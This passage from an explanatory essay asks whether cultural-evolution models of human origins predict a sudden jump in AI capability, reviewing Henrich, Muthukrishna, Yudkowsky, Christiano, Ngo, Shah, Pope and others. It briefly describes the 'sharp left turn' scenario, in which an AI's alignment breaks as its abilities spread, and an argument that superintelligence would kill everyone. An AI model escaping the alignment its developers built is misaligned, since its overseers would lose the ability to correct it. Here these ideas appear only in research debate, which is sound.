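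Other archaeologists have argued that Tasmanians gave up particular tools because they no longer needed them in their climate. Henrich replies that the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived further south in a similar maritime climate and hunted similar prey, but had bows, barbed spears, seal nets and sewn capes. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi were about 5,500 people who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. They tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging societies.

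The loss of fishing, a well-known part of the case, is in doubt. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which many archaeologists take as evidence that people stopped fishing. Everett Bassett has argued that the older bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, so people may not have been fishing before then either. Henrich says his argument does not depend on fishing.

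In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject the whole explanation. They mainly dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In simulations where learners copy the most common behaviour, or copy only a parent, a larger population does not produce more skill. If learners copy at random, population size matters only within a certain range. Many field studies suggest that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents.

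Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a loss of skill would make people abandon a tool. They imagine a group whose catch with nets falls from 100 fish a day to 90 after an epidemic. The survivors could switch to hand lines, as Henrich's account requires, but they could also practise more, trade more, or accept the smaller catch because there are fewer people to feed. Vaesen and colleagues conclude that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with Henrich's model, even in the case it was meant to explain.

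Henrich had anticipated part of the objection about parents. He calculated that if people sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy their parents, skill changes more slowly but the critical number of learners stays the same. This answers the critics only if people in small societies learn from outstanding individuals reasonably often. Experiments give the model some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that laboratory participants are more likely to build on each other's work when they can teach or talk, and when their groups are larger or partially connected. But these experiments don't show how people learned in prehistoric Tasmania, so the model is only a possible explanation of the losses there.

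### When brains and culture grow together

The simulations described so far hold the learners' brains constant. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Henrich and their co-author let brains evolve too. They assume that larger brains hold more knowledge but need more energy, and that knowledge helps animals survive. An animal can gain knowledge by working things out alone or by learning from others.

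In the simulation, an animal's risk of dying before it reproduces is (*B*²/10,000) × e^(−*λk*/*B*), where *B* is the size of its brain, *k* is how much it knows, and *λ* is how much knowledge helps in its environment. With a brain of size 50 and no knowledge, the risk is 25%. If the animal fills that brain with knowledge and *λ* is 2, the risk falls to about 3%. A large brain therefore makes an animal more likely to die young unless enough knowledge is available to fill it.

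Muthukrishna and colleagues began their simulation with 50 groups of ten animals that learned only on their own, and ran it for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at human generation lengths. Brain size, reliance on social learning, and the ability to choose knowledgeable individuals to learn from could all evolve.

The feedback loop that Henrich proposed between brains and culture starts under some conditions, and group size becomes part of it. Groups that know more can support more members, and larger groups contain more knowledge to copy, which favours better social learners with larger brains. Young animals also spend longer learning from adults other than their parents.

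Most simulated species never reach this stage. They go on learning mainly by themselves, because social learning is useless when nobody knows much. Even when Muthukrishna and colleagues started with animals that learned only from others, individual learners quickly took over, and social learning recovered only after they had built up some knowledge. Runaway growth needed several conditions at once:

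- Animals must copy each other very accurately.
- Individual learning must work well enough to give others something to copy, but not so well that copying is pointless.
- The environment must reward knowledge enough to pay for a large brain.
- The most knowledgeable animals must have slightly more offspring than the rest, but not many more. Strong competition favours large-brained individual learners, and their populations often die out.

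The fidelity required depends heavily on how the ancestors learned. If they were purely individual learners, fidelity had to be close to 100%. If they were already social learners, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded about 85%. Muthukrishna and colleagues think that real ancestors were in between, but closer to individual learners. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation to make social learning hard to evolve, which may exaggerate the threshold.

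*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) found that a similar loop can start in a social species that occasionally invents useful but mentally demanding behaviours. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) concludes that accurate copying evolves when individual learning takes little effort and is common, and inaccurate copying when it takes more effort and is infrequent. If few species can learn easily and often on their own, that could explain why so many learn socially but so few accumulate culture.

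Muthukrishna and colleagues compared their simulated species with real primates. Brain size and group size have a correlation of 0.72 among simulated species that rely mainly on social learning, against 0.48 to 0.61 in primates. The match is much poorer for brain size and the length of the juvenile period, which have a correlation of 0.17 in the simulation and 0.61 in primates, although the juvenile period is measured differently in the two cases. Part of the correlation between brain size and group size follows from the simulation's assumptions, because one rule lets knowledgeable groups grow larger, though no rule links brain size directly to group size. Patterns among living primates are also weak evidence that human ancestors went through a runaway loop, since rival theories of brain evolution predict some of the same patterns.

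The hypothesis also allows for large brains without culture. A letter in Inference (2021) suggests octopuses and their relatives as possible examples, because many are solitary, die soon after breeding, and solve problems without help. Its authors had not yet tested this idea.

### Bursts without better brains

Oren Kolodny, Nicole Creanza and Marcus Feldman showed in 2015 that technology can advance in bursts even if the inventors never change. In their model, some innovations are rare leaps that depend on luck. Each leap makes a group of related tools easy to invent, as the first fish hook would soon lead to lines, bait and sinkers. People can also combine tools from different groups. The number of tools can therefore stay nearly level for a long time and then climb quickly.

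A sudden increase in the archaeological record is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the brain. The model, combined with Derex's point that one natural effect can reveal others, gives a simple reason why people with modern brains might have taken tens of thousands of years to start farming.

### Tools and the problems they solve

*Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) presents a model in which both technology and the problems people want to solve can change. In most models of technology, those problems are fixed or left out. Winters and Charbonneau represent a society's technology as a string of ones and zeros, and its needs, problems and goals as a second string, called the search space. Technology is more effective when the two strings match more closely. A longer technology string represents more complex technology, and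 a longer search space represents more ambitious goals.

A society earns resources equal to the length of its search space times its effectiveness, minus the length of its technology times its ineffectiveness. Suppose the search space and the technology are both strings of ten digits, and two changes would make them identical. Effectiveness is then 0.8, and the society earns 10 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = 6 units. If six changes were needed, the society would lose 2 units. A society with strings of 100 digits and an effectiveness of 0.8 would earn 60 units. Resources determine how many changes a society can try in each generation, so complex societies that remain effective can explore faster.

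Each change randomly adds, removes or flips one digit in either string. One setting for technology and another for the search space control how often a society accepts a change only if it improves the match, and how often it accepts the change regardless. Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulated societies for each combination of settings, for up to 10,000 generations. About 98% of runs ended because the society ran out of resources.

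Societies that accepted changes mostly at random collapsed quickly, because their tools stopped matching their needs. Societies that accepted almost only improvements lasted longer, but most of the survivors stayed very simple, with strings averaging about 11 digits. Their technology fitted their needs so well that few single changes looked better. Survival was highest when societies accepted changes to technology regardless of merit 5% of the time and changes to goals 20% of the time, but even then only about 11% lasted the full 10,000 generations.

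Simulated societies needed some randomness to push them out of comfortable dead ends, and strong enough selection to keep their technology working, in order to grow over the long term. Once a society grew large enough, its extra resources let it find improvements more often, and growth accelerated. Chance mattered a great deal, since societies with identical settings could collapse, stagnate or take off. If real history works this way, a species could have everything it needs for open-ended technology and still never develop it.

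The 98% figure depends on which settings the researchers tried, and they deliberately included many unpromising ones, so it doesn't estimate how often real societies fail. The model also leaves out trade, war and borrowing between societies. A real society about to lose a technology might have relearned it from its neighbours, so isolation could make collapse too common in the model.

### Have humans or AI crossed such a threshold?

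A threshold in a model of culture is not very surprising, since a culture starts to grow as soon as people add knowledge faster than they lose it. The models are useful because they show which abilities and circumstances can make the gains exceed the losses. They also show that step 3 of the hominid variation argument, in which a small biological change has very large results, is possible.

Nobody has made the measurements needed to determine whether humans crossed such a threshold. Lewis and Laland noted in 2012 that there were no data on how accurately different species copy, and Henrich hoped that experiments would supply values of *a* and *b* for particular tools. Without these numbers, we can't tell whether chimpanzees are just below a threshold in copying fidelity, far below it, or above it but held back by something else, such as small and isolated groups. Stone tools can't show whether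 humans crossed a threshold either, because a population that drifted slowly across one would leave much the same record as one whose technology had always been accelerating.

The models also differ in where they place the threshold, which affects any comparison with AI. Henrich suggests that modern humans may have had better tools than Neanderthals because they lived in larger or more sociable groups, not because they had better brains. If so, the decisive change was in how many people learned from each other, which would tell us little about what happens when a single AI system becomes slightly more intelligent. A threshold in individual learning ability would be more relevant to that question.

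Some of the variables don't carry over to AI, at least in the same form. In the cultural brain simulation, every learner dies and takes its knowledge with it, and the penalty for brain size rises with the square of that size. Developers can copy a trained AI system exactly and keep it for as long as they like. AI agents that explain things to each other in words may still lose some knowledge each time, and researchers have begun to measure how much. But to predict a jump from these measurements, we would also need to know how quickly the agents add knowledge and whether the gains are close to overtaking the losses.

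## Whether evolution's path from apes to humans predicts a jump in AI

In models of culture, a small improvement in learning can carry a population past a threshold. This would support forecasting a jump in AI only if AI development resembled human evolution in whatever respect mattered. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes our rapid rise from ape-like ancestors as the usual evidence for expecting discontinuous progress in AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made this argument since 2008. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, published an influential reply in 2018.

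### Thresholds and chain reactions

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Surprised by Brains*, imagined two observers who know the universe well but have never met an intelligent being. They argue about what the first humans might do with language. One predicts that thousands of brains, building on each other's work, will design complex machines within centuries. The other objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. This sceptic also asks why chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genome with humans, wouldn't be 95% as good at trading ideas.

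The believer answers that a slightly more complex brain might bring far greater returns, but can only guess why. Perhaps childhood learning compounds, or slightly better abstraction lets a mind search possible designs much faster, or a single missing part makes as much difference as that between walking and flying. In the comments, Yudkowsky conceded that the analogy was superficial and could not settle the debate. He meant it as a warning against rejecting a prediction only because it sounds absurd.

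A reader suggested a more ordinary reason for the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Once early humans evolved a useful change in their brains, chimpanzees had almost no way to acquire it, because genes rarely cross between species. People, however, often copy each other's innovations. The gap therefore depends both on how far humans advanced and on how little the two species shared.

Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrated a threshold with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if *k* is below 1. Enrico Fermi's team raised *k* in small steps by pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons. After each step the neutron level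 rose and settled, until *k* reached 1.0006 and the level began doubling every two minutes. The same arithmetic applies to the rope-makers in the previous section.

Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. For AI, *k* would describe what happens when an AI uses its improved abilities to improve itself further. Progress peters out if each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and accelerates if each leads to a larger one.

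He thinks human evolution gives some reason to expect large returns. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as going from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although he calls this comparison heavily oversimplified. Brains also grew about fourfold, which is further evidence because, if extra thinking had stopped being worthwhile, a more efficient brain could have done the same work at a smaller size and used less energy. Our ancestors also couldn't use their discoveries to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI might.

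This is reasonable evidence that better brains kept being useful while brains were growing. It is weaker evidence about what happens beyond the human level, because brains had reached their modern size by about 300,000 years ago. Yudkowsky accepts that the returns to better brains may have levelled off since then.

### Which change mattered?

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. Its online supplement returns to the chain reaction in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that humans have no special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains became larger and better in small steps, yet a huge gap in ability opened up between humans and chimpanzees. They conclude that if this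 can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that nobody knows which change was decisive in the path from apes to humans. It may have been communication, the grasp of abstract concepts that made communication valuable, something nobody has thought of, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. Without knowing which, people can't tell how close AI is to a similar threshold. They accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest that better long-term memory could be a missing piece instead.

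*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* warns against assuming that whatever humans are unusually good at caused their rise. Human children absorb far more knowledge than young chimpanzees do, but that doesn't show that the same difference set off the rise of humans. Similarly, Chihuahuas are very different from wolves, but nobody would explain this by saying that their ancestors had an overhang of loyalty and harmlessness.

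Yudkowsky's emphasis on brain size has varied. In 2013 he wrote that we can learn very little from the size of the human brain, because most of the difference from chimpanzees is almost certainly in how the brain processes information. He reasoned that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, since organs can change size quickly. The 2025 supplement calls the human brain a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware.

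If brain size was decisive, developers might cross a threshold just by training larger models, but if the way the brain works was decisive, they might first need a new idea. The supplement lists about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or about five successive fourfold increases. A fourfold increase can't be enough from every starting point, so the comparison with brains doesn't show which increase would matter.

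Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would be deadly whether it arrived quickly or slowly, so their main claim does not depend on a sudden jump. They argue that a threshold would mainly leave people less time to react.

### Gains that come only once

If humans pulled ahead because they became able to pool knowledge, the gain might not be repeatable. Yudkowsky discusses this objection at length in the 2013 paper. Humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but there are also far more humans, and they can talk and write. The more of the difference we attribute to numbers and language, the less we can attribute to better individual brains, and the less reason we have to expect a comparable gain from a better artificial brain.

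Yudkowsky replies that language can't be the whole explanation. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. Humans may also be only slightly past the communication threshold. They explain things slowly in words, while AI systems might copy whole skills from each other.

But the first small amount of sharing may matter most. Suppose, very roughly, that a society's achievements equal its population multiplied by the share of discoveries that people pass on. A hundred million people who share nothing would score zero, while a thousand people who share 1% would score 10. If both groups shared at least 1%, however, better sharing could not make up for the smaller population, because a thousand people who share everything would score 1,000 and a hundred million who share 1% would score a million.

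Yudkowsky offers the printing press as evidence against this view. Printing improved communication long after people had begun to speak and write, yet the gains that followed seem to have been larger. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed several thresholds, but he strongly doubts that they crossed all the important ones.

If humans pulled ahead by crossing a threshold that AI has already passed or can't cross, a jump in AI would still be possible, but it would require a different threshold. Human evolution would not show that such a threshold exists, so it would be less useful as evidence for a jump.

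### What evolution selected for

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because they differ only slightly from humans biologically but have not transformed the world.

Christiano's answer is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the abilities that make humans so powerful. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* credits Richard Ngo with naming the argument in 2020. It has five steps:

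1. A chimpanzee's success in surviving and reproducing depends mostly on abilities other than designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture.
2. Natural selection therefore did little to improve those abilities, so there may have been simple changes that would have improved them greatly.
3. When conditions changed and the abilities became more valuable, selection began to favour them, and they improved quickly.
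4. AI developers select for usefulness throughout.
5. They will therefore adopt simple, useful changes early, and usefulness will rise fairly smoothly.

Chicken breeding gives an idealised example of the second and third steps. Suppose a farmer spends a hundred generations breeding hens to lay more eggs and ignores feather colour. Egg production rises slowly, because the farmer has already used the easy improvements. If customers then start asking for white hens, the flock might turn white in a few generations. The sudden change in colour would not be a reason to expect a sudden change in egg production.

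In a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano described smooth but very fast progress, in which AI doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three.

Christiano also raised an objection to his own argument. Evolution always selects for fitness, which roughly means success in leaving descendants, and humans have taken over the world. On this view, evolution did produce a sudden jump in what it was selecting for.

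He replied that natural selection can't look ahead, so it can't favour a skill for its benefit to distant descendants. He added that selection acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. A woman who discovers a better way to store food and teaches it to the whole camp helps her neighbours' children as much as her own, so her genes may become no more common even though the camp does much better.

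The second reply works better for teaching than for learning. Someone who copies the storage method benefits directly, so selection could favour good learners even if it did little for generous teachers. But learners need something worth copying, and in the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, social learning was not advantageous until individuals had built up some knowledge on their own. Building up that knowledge would be one way for selection pressures to change.

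Christiano's argument may explain how humans became able to accumulate technology. But the growth since farming began came with no known comparable change in brains, so it needs a cultural explanation.

### Would developers overlook something too?

Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* tests Christiano's argument by examining two claims it seems to need. The first is that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%, but warned that both are hard to define.

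To answer the first, Ngo considered why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can form words, have nothing like an early language. He gave three possible explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important:

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
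| The skills are not very useful without near-human thinking and social skills | 40% | A rapid gain is more likely |
| The skills would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% | Christiano's argument is stronger |
| The skills are too complex to acquire without near-human thinking and social skills | 15% | A rapid gain is more likely |

In support of the first explanation, Ngo suggests that culture becomes much more useful once animals copy accurately enough or live in larger groups. The second explanation concerns cooperation, since language is no use to a lone speaker and a listener needs some protection against lies. But animals have evolved other kinds of altruism despite similar problems, often starting among relatives, so Ngo doubts that this obstacle was decisive. He still finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees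 useful cultural skills.

Ngo describes these figures as rough personal judgements. They favour a jump by 55% to 45%. A reader multiplied Ngo's probabilities for the two main questions, found only a 15% chance that both answers were yes, and asked why Ngo had become only slightly more confident in a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that such a detailed argument leaves out most of the relevant considerations, and that people may be arguing about the wrong thing. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the two answers are independent, and Ngo thought they were closely connected.

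Ngo's first reason for doubting AI developers is their history. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks, the basis of modern AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early ones. When researchers return to a good idea after neglecting it for years, its effect may depend on how much computing power they have by then. Some ideas help less as computers become more powerful. Others might make a program twice as good on a small computer and ten times as good on a large one, so finding one late would produce a larger jump.

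Developers also don't select directly for usefulness at every level. They train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its score on a task, which they often choose because it is easy to measure. Ngo's example is GPT-3, whose skills carried over from its training task to others. An ability that the score doesn't reward could stay weak and then improve abruptly, much as Christiano says happened in evolution. Christiano agrees that this often happens within a single training process, but says it doesn't happen to the AI research community as a whole.

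This reply is fairly strong when many developers compete, because one of them can change the training task if the resulting system isn't useful. It is weaker if they all rely on the same measure or don't know what to measure. Ngo also mentions a reason to expect smoother progress, which is that an incomplete AI may still be valuable because people can do the parts of a job that it can't. An animal in the wild must have every ability its way of life requires.

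### A poor search or a different target

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that Ngo's questions missed Christiano's point. Shah took it for granted that simple changes to chimpanzees would help them accumulate culture, since humans had evolved. He thought the important difference was that evolution had selected for something other than accumulating culture.

Shah compared this to a physicist who needs abstract algebra for a new project. After years of physics, the physicist learns algebra much faster than a beginner would, so a graph of algebra skill shows a sudden jump. But this doesn't mean the physicist had been studying algebra badly, because the goal until then had been to learn physics.

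Ngo replied that culture eventually became extremely useful for fitness, so we can say either that evolution was not selecting for culture or that it was selecting for fitness badly. He thought the two descriptions were roughly equivalent. Shah accepted that the second description was not wrong but found it unhelpful, because people plan ahead far better than evolution does. He preferred to drop words such as "trying" and "dumb" and ask only which traits selection favoured.

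Shah asked Ngo whether a monkey with slightly more culture than its neighbours would have more children. If not, natural selection would not have favoured culture, however useful it might be to the species a million years later. AI developers, by contrast, can reward an early version of an ability for its usefulness or its promise.

Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to improve much more smoothly than human ancestors had, if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a path about as abrupt as the human one. They therefore disagreed about whether the early steps towards culture are useful, or at least visible to someone looking for them.

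### Do partial abilities bring partial benefits?

Yudkowsky attacked the same part of Christiano's argument in 2021. He said that chimpanzees can't build a nuclear power station because they aren't general enough, whatever evolution selected them for. Nuclear engineering requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and no animal evolved a separate ability for each. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping hand-axes and outwitting other humans, yet they can handle all of these fields.

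He concluded that a fairly small addition to an ape's brain can bring a very wide range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might stumble on something similar. Natural selection usually changes only a few genes at a time, so the addition can't have been very complicated. He thought that optimizing for a different target might change when such an ability appears, but would not divide it into small, useful pieces. As an example, he suggested that no other primate can learn to drive with only ten times as many accidents as a human.

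Yudkowsky conceded that the path to general ability should look at least somewhat different if developers were selecting for it. He also found it very plausible that AI would become general at an earlier and weaker stage than human ancestors did. But he said this did not guarantee years of gradual economic growth, because a company could quickly give the first general system a hundred times more computing power.

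Christiano expected AI to become gradually more valuable in many industries and to overtake human researchers at about the point when it matched their speed. He compared this with cultural evolution, which should overtake genetic evolution when the two are equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. The comparison is hard to test against the archaeological record because nobody has a common unit for measuring improvements in genes and tools.

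Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a partial version of an ability brings a proportionate part of the full benefit when someone selects for that ability throughout its development. Christiano's argument depends on this being roughly true of AI, and Yudkowsky's depends on there being an important exception.

The rope-makers show why steady selection might not be enough. Each of them teaches two pupils, who learn with probability *p*, so below the threshold a single inventor's skill reaches 1/(1 − 2*p*) people on average, counting the inventor. Suppose that a breeder raises *p* by one percentage point at a time:

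| Chance that each pupil learns | Average number of people reached |
|---|---|
| 45% | 10 |
| 46% | 12.5 |
| 47% | 16.7 |
| 48% | 25 |
| 49% | 50 |
| Above 50% | No limit except the supply of pupils |

The breeder makes the same small improvement each time, but each one adds more benefit than the last. The earlier gains give some warning, because a skill that reaches 50 people is already more useful than one that reaches ten. If AI has a similar threshold, how much warning people get will depend on how quickly developers approach it.

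### Evidence from breeding animals and training AI

Field researchers could look for evidence on Shah's question by checking whether chimpanzees that learn well from others leave more surviving young, after allowing for health, rank and their mothers' skills. If they do, selection already favours some of the abilities behind culture, which would weaken the first step of Christiano's argument. If they do not, his claim that evolution was selecting for other things would look stronger.

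A breeding experiment would be more direct. Researchers could breed one population for building on others' discoveries and another for solving problems alone. If the first population improved steadily from the start, this would support Christiano. If it improved only after researchers also bred it for better memory or reasoning, Ngo's first or third explanation would be more likely. Researchers would need to measure both how accurately the animals copied and how much their groups accumulated, because copying accuracy could rise smoothly while accumulation jumped.

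The full experiment would take too long. Ngo imagined about 100,000 years of moderate selection, which is 4,000 chimpanzee generations of 25 years each. Even mice, at four generations a year, would need a thousand years. A shorter experiment could show whether social learning responds to selection at all, but a failure might only show that mice are a poor choice of animal.

AI is much quicker to test. Developers could train a series of models that differ by small steps in size or amount of training, and measure how much useful work each can do. A sudden gain in an ability that nobody had been trying to improve would fit Christiano's account, but a sudden gain across many kinds of work that developers had been paying to improve for years would count against it. The evidence against it would be stronger if the gain followed a small change in the models.

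The choice of case matters as much as the size of the jump. Christiano estimated in 2021 that DeepMind's Go-playing programs were about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He thought this was consistent with his view because few people had previously invested much in computer Go. Yudkowsky considered Go a good example of how AI progress happens. To avoid such disputes, researchers would have to agree beforehand which abilities developers were already working hard to improve and what size of jump would count.

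## Whether AI already has what culture gave humans

If humans became powerful by accumulating culture, AI may already have made a similar jump. Language models learn from text written over thousands of years, so they start with what humans took longest to acquire. Several writers conclude that the rise of humans is a poor guide to AI, because a gain of that kind can happen only once. Their critics accept much of the history but dispute the conclusion.

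### Steps from zero to one

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that two abilities separate modern humans from chimpanzees: symbolic language, which lets people represent complex ideas and pass them on, and technology that improves from one generation to the next. Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences because chimpanzees have neither, and says that nobody can make the same jump again. A superhuman physicist, for example, could slightly improve our already very accurate predictions of the planets' motion, but could not go from no physics to some physics a second time.

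Vinding adds that the leap came late. The first humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics, but nobody was there to teach it. People built that knowledge over thousands of years, mostly by exchanging ideas, so he argues that an improvement inside a single machine would not have a comparable effect by itself. He therefore thinks one AI system is unlikely to suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else, although he warns against complacency about other risks.

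He also disputes the idea that all humans fall within a narrow range of ability that AI will cross quickly. On the usual chess rating scale, a beginner scores about 300, the highest rating a human has reached is 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. By that estimate, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997. Chess suits his argument unusually well, though, because even a perfect player can only force the best available result, and nobody knows of a similar limit in engineering.

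Vinding gives a good reason not to expect the same leap twice, but a different leap remains possible. The main argument depends on how we describe the steps. Some animals improve what they learn from each other, as the moss-sponging chimpanzees did, so the starting point may not have been exactly zero. Later inventions can also look like steps from zero. Someone living 10,000 years ago could have said correctly that language arises only once, but writing was still to come. Copying trained AI systems exactly, which is impossible with people, may be another such step.

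### A library from the start

Another argument against a sudden jump in AI comes from the cultural intelligence hypothesis, a version of the cultural explanation whose supporters cite Herrmann's toddler study. Early humans had to build up knowledge and the ability to learn it together, because neither was much use without the other. Language models didn't have this problem, because a huge stock of human knowledge already existed and developers rewarded them for using it from the start. That stock changes little while a model is being developed, so only the model's ability to learn from it has been improving, under fairly steady pressure. This is a more specific form of the changing selection pressures argument.

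The argument has two weak points, which its supporters acknowledge. An AI with access to text may not be able to use it, and its ability to do so could still improve abruptly. The stock of knowledge will also stop being roughly constant once AI starts adding to it substantially.

### What evolution threw away

Nate Soares is associated with a scenario called the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread across many fields while the methods that kept it aligned with human wishes stop working. People who expect this often draw an analogy to evolution. Evolution slowly built the human brain, which then learned much faster than genes change, so human abilities came to exceed anything evolution had built in directly. These people worry that gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, will similarly produce a system that learns in its own, much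 faster way.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap had a cause that AI developers have no reason to reproduce. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update in that time. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, each generation still passes on about 120,000 updates. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

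This estimate treats one update in a brain as equivalent to one generation of natural selection, which is little more than a guess. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, culture would still be about a thousand times faster.

On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly, but this mattered little until people could pass on what they learned. AI developers waste far less learning, because they put most of their computing power into one long training run instead of training millions of small models and deleting each one. Pope mentions an exception, a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power for an inner learning process as for the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost none of the inner learning.

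Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which discards the work that went into the old one. But new models also use far more computing power. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11% of what the newest one uses. Even if developers could recover all of that work, they would gain only about 11%, whereas Pope estimates a factor of 100,000 for humans.

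Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI could speed up AI research or collect its own training data, for example by running biological experiments much faster than people do. He expects either of these to produce a smaller jump than culture did. He also expects AI's abilities to broaden only as its training data does, since humans became so versatile by learning about more and more subjects.

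Pope's comparison is stronger for training than for what a system learns while people are using it. A model might spend hours learning how a company's software works and retain nothing when the task ends, unless somebody saves its notes or trains a later model on them. This is a small version of the waste Pope describes in animals. An easy way to prevent it could bring a gain that his figures don't include.

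### Did animals really lose everything?

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that animals pass on a great deal without changing their genes. Parents teach their young or let them watch, and a mother's condition during pregnancy can affect her offspring. This is so useful that it has evolved repeatedly. If any species could have made huge gains by retaining what it learned, Kulveit argued, many other species would have built civilisations.

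Kulveit listed several other candidates for the decisive change. Ideas may have begun to spread like an infection once each person who had one passed it to more than one other person, as with the rope-makers. People may have needed ever larger brains to outwit rivals whose brains were also growing, or to manage life in large groups. They may also have domesticated themselves by favouring less aggressive companions, which made cooperation easier. Kulveit thought we can't easily draw lessons for AI because we don't know which of these happened, or whether several did. He added that this uncertainty would not make evolution strong evidence for the sharp left turn either.

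Pope answered that animals already pass on as much knowledge as their ways of passing it on allow. A lion cub that watches its mother hunt gets a head start, but its own cubs get the same one, whereas in humans the head start grows with each generation. This reply fits the field evidence well, since many animals keep traditions for a long time but few add to them.

However, the reply doesn't explain what turned a fixed head start into a growing one. In several of the mathematical models, a slight improvement in copying is enough. If that is what happened, a small change did have enormous results. To rule out a similar change in AI, Pope would have to show that AI systems don't already have a weak way of passing on knowledge, one that does not yet let knowledge accumulate.

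### Reading what others took millennia to write

The existing stock of human knowledge could also make a jump larger. The first humans who were good at learning from others had little to learn until people made more discoveries. An AI that suddenly became as good at learning as a bright student would have thousands of years of discoveries to learn from. This is an overhang argument in which the unused resource is knowledge.

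Suppose each of the roughly 480 generations since farming began added one book to a library. The library would take 480 generations to write, but a newcomer who learned to read could catch up in the time it takes to read 480 books.

When GPT-2 was new, a supporter of this argument imagined that every model might learn only superficially until someone found an algorithm whose understanding deepened as it read more. Since then, models have trained on a large share of what people have written and have become better at using it over several generations, so developers have already used up part of this overhang. The rest may lie in connecting results that no single person has ever known together, because nobody can read everything in a large field.

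Rohin Shah argued that AI might not need culture in the way humans did. He was responding to the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, in which the penalty for a large brain rises with the square of its size. Suppose, very roughly, that a species needs 100 units of brain to discover everything useful. A single brain of that size would have a penalty of 100², or 10,000. If 100 brains each used one unit for discovery and two for learning from the others, each would have a penalty of 3², or 9, for a total of 900. Under these conditions, a species does much better to divide up the work and share the results.

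Shah expected the cost of AI to rise roughly in proportion to its size. One large system would then cost 100 and the hundred small ones 300, so sharing would no longer save anything. A trained system also doesn't have to die, which removes the other reason for passing knowledge on. Shah still expected AI to learn from people, because that lets it use what they know. But he pointed out that this only takes it to about the human level, and that it would have to make further discoveries itself.

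If he is right, AI may never face a threshold in social learning like the one humans may have crossed. Its progress beyond human knowledge would depend on how well it works things out alone, which could improve smoothly or suddenly. Shah said the simulation made him expect discontinuities in AI only slightly more. His cost comparison also leaves out time. Many copies can work on different problems at once, but they then have to share what they find.

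### One brain design, every invention

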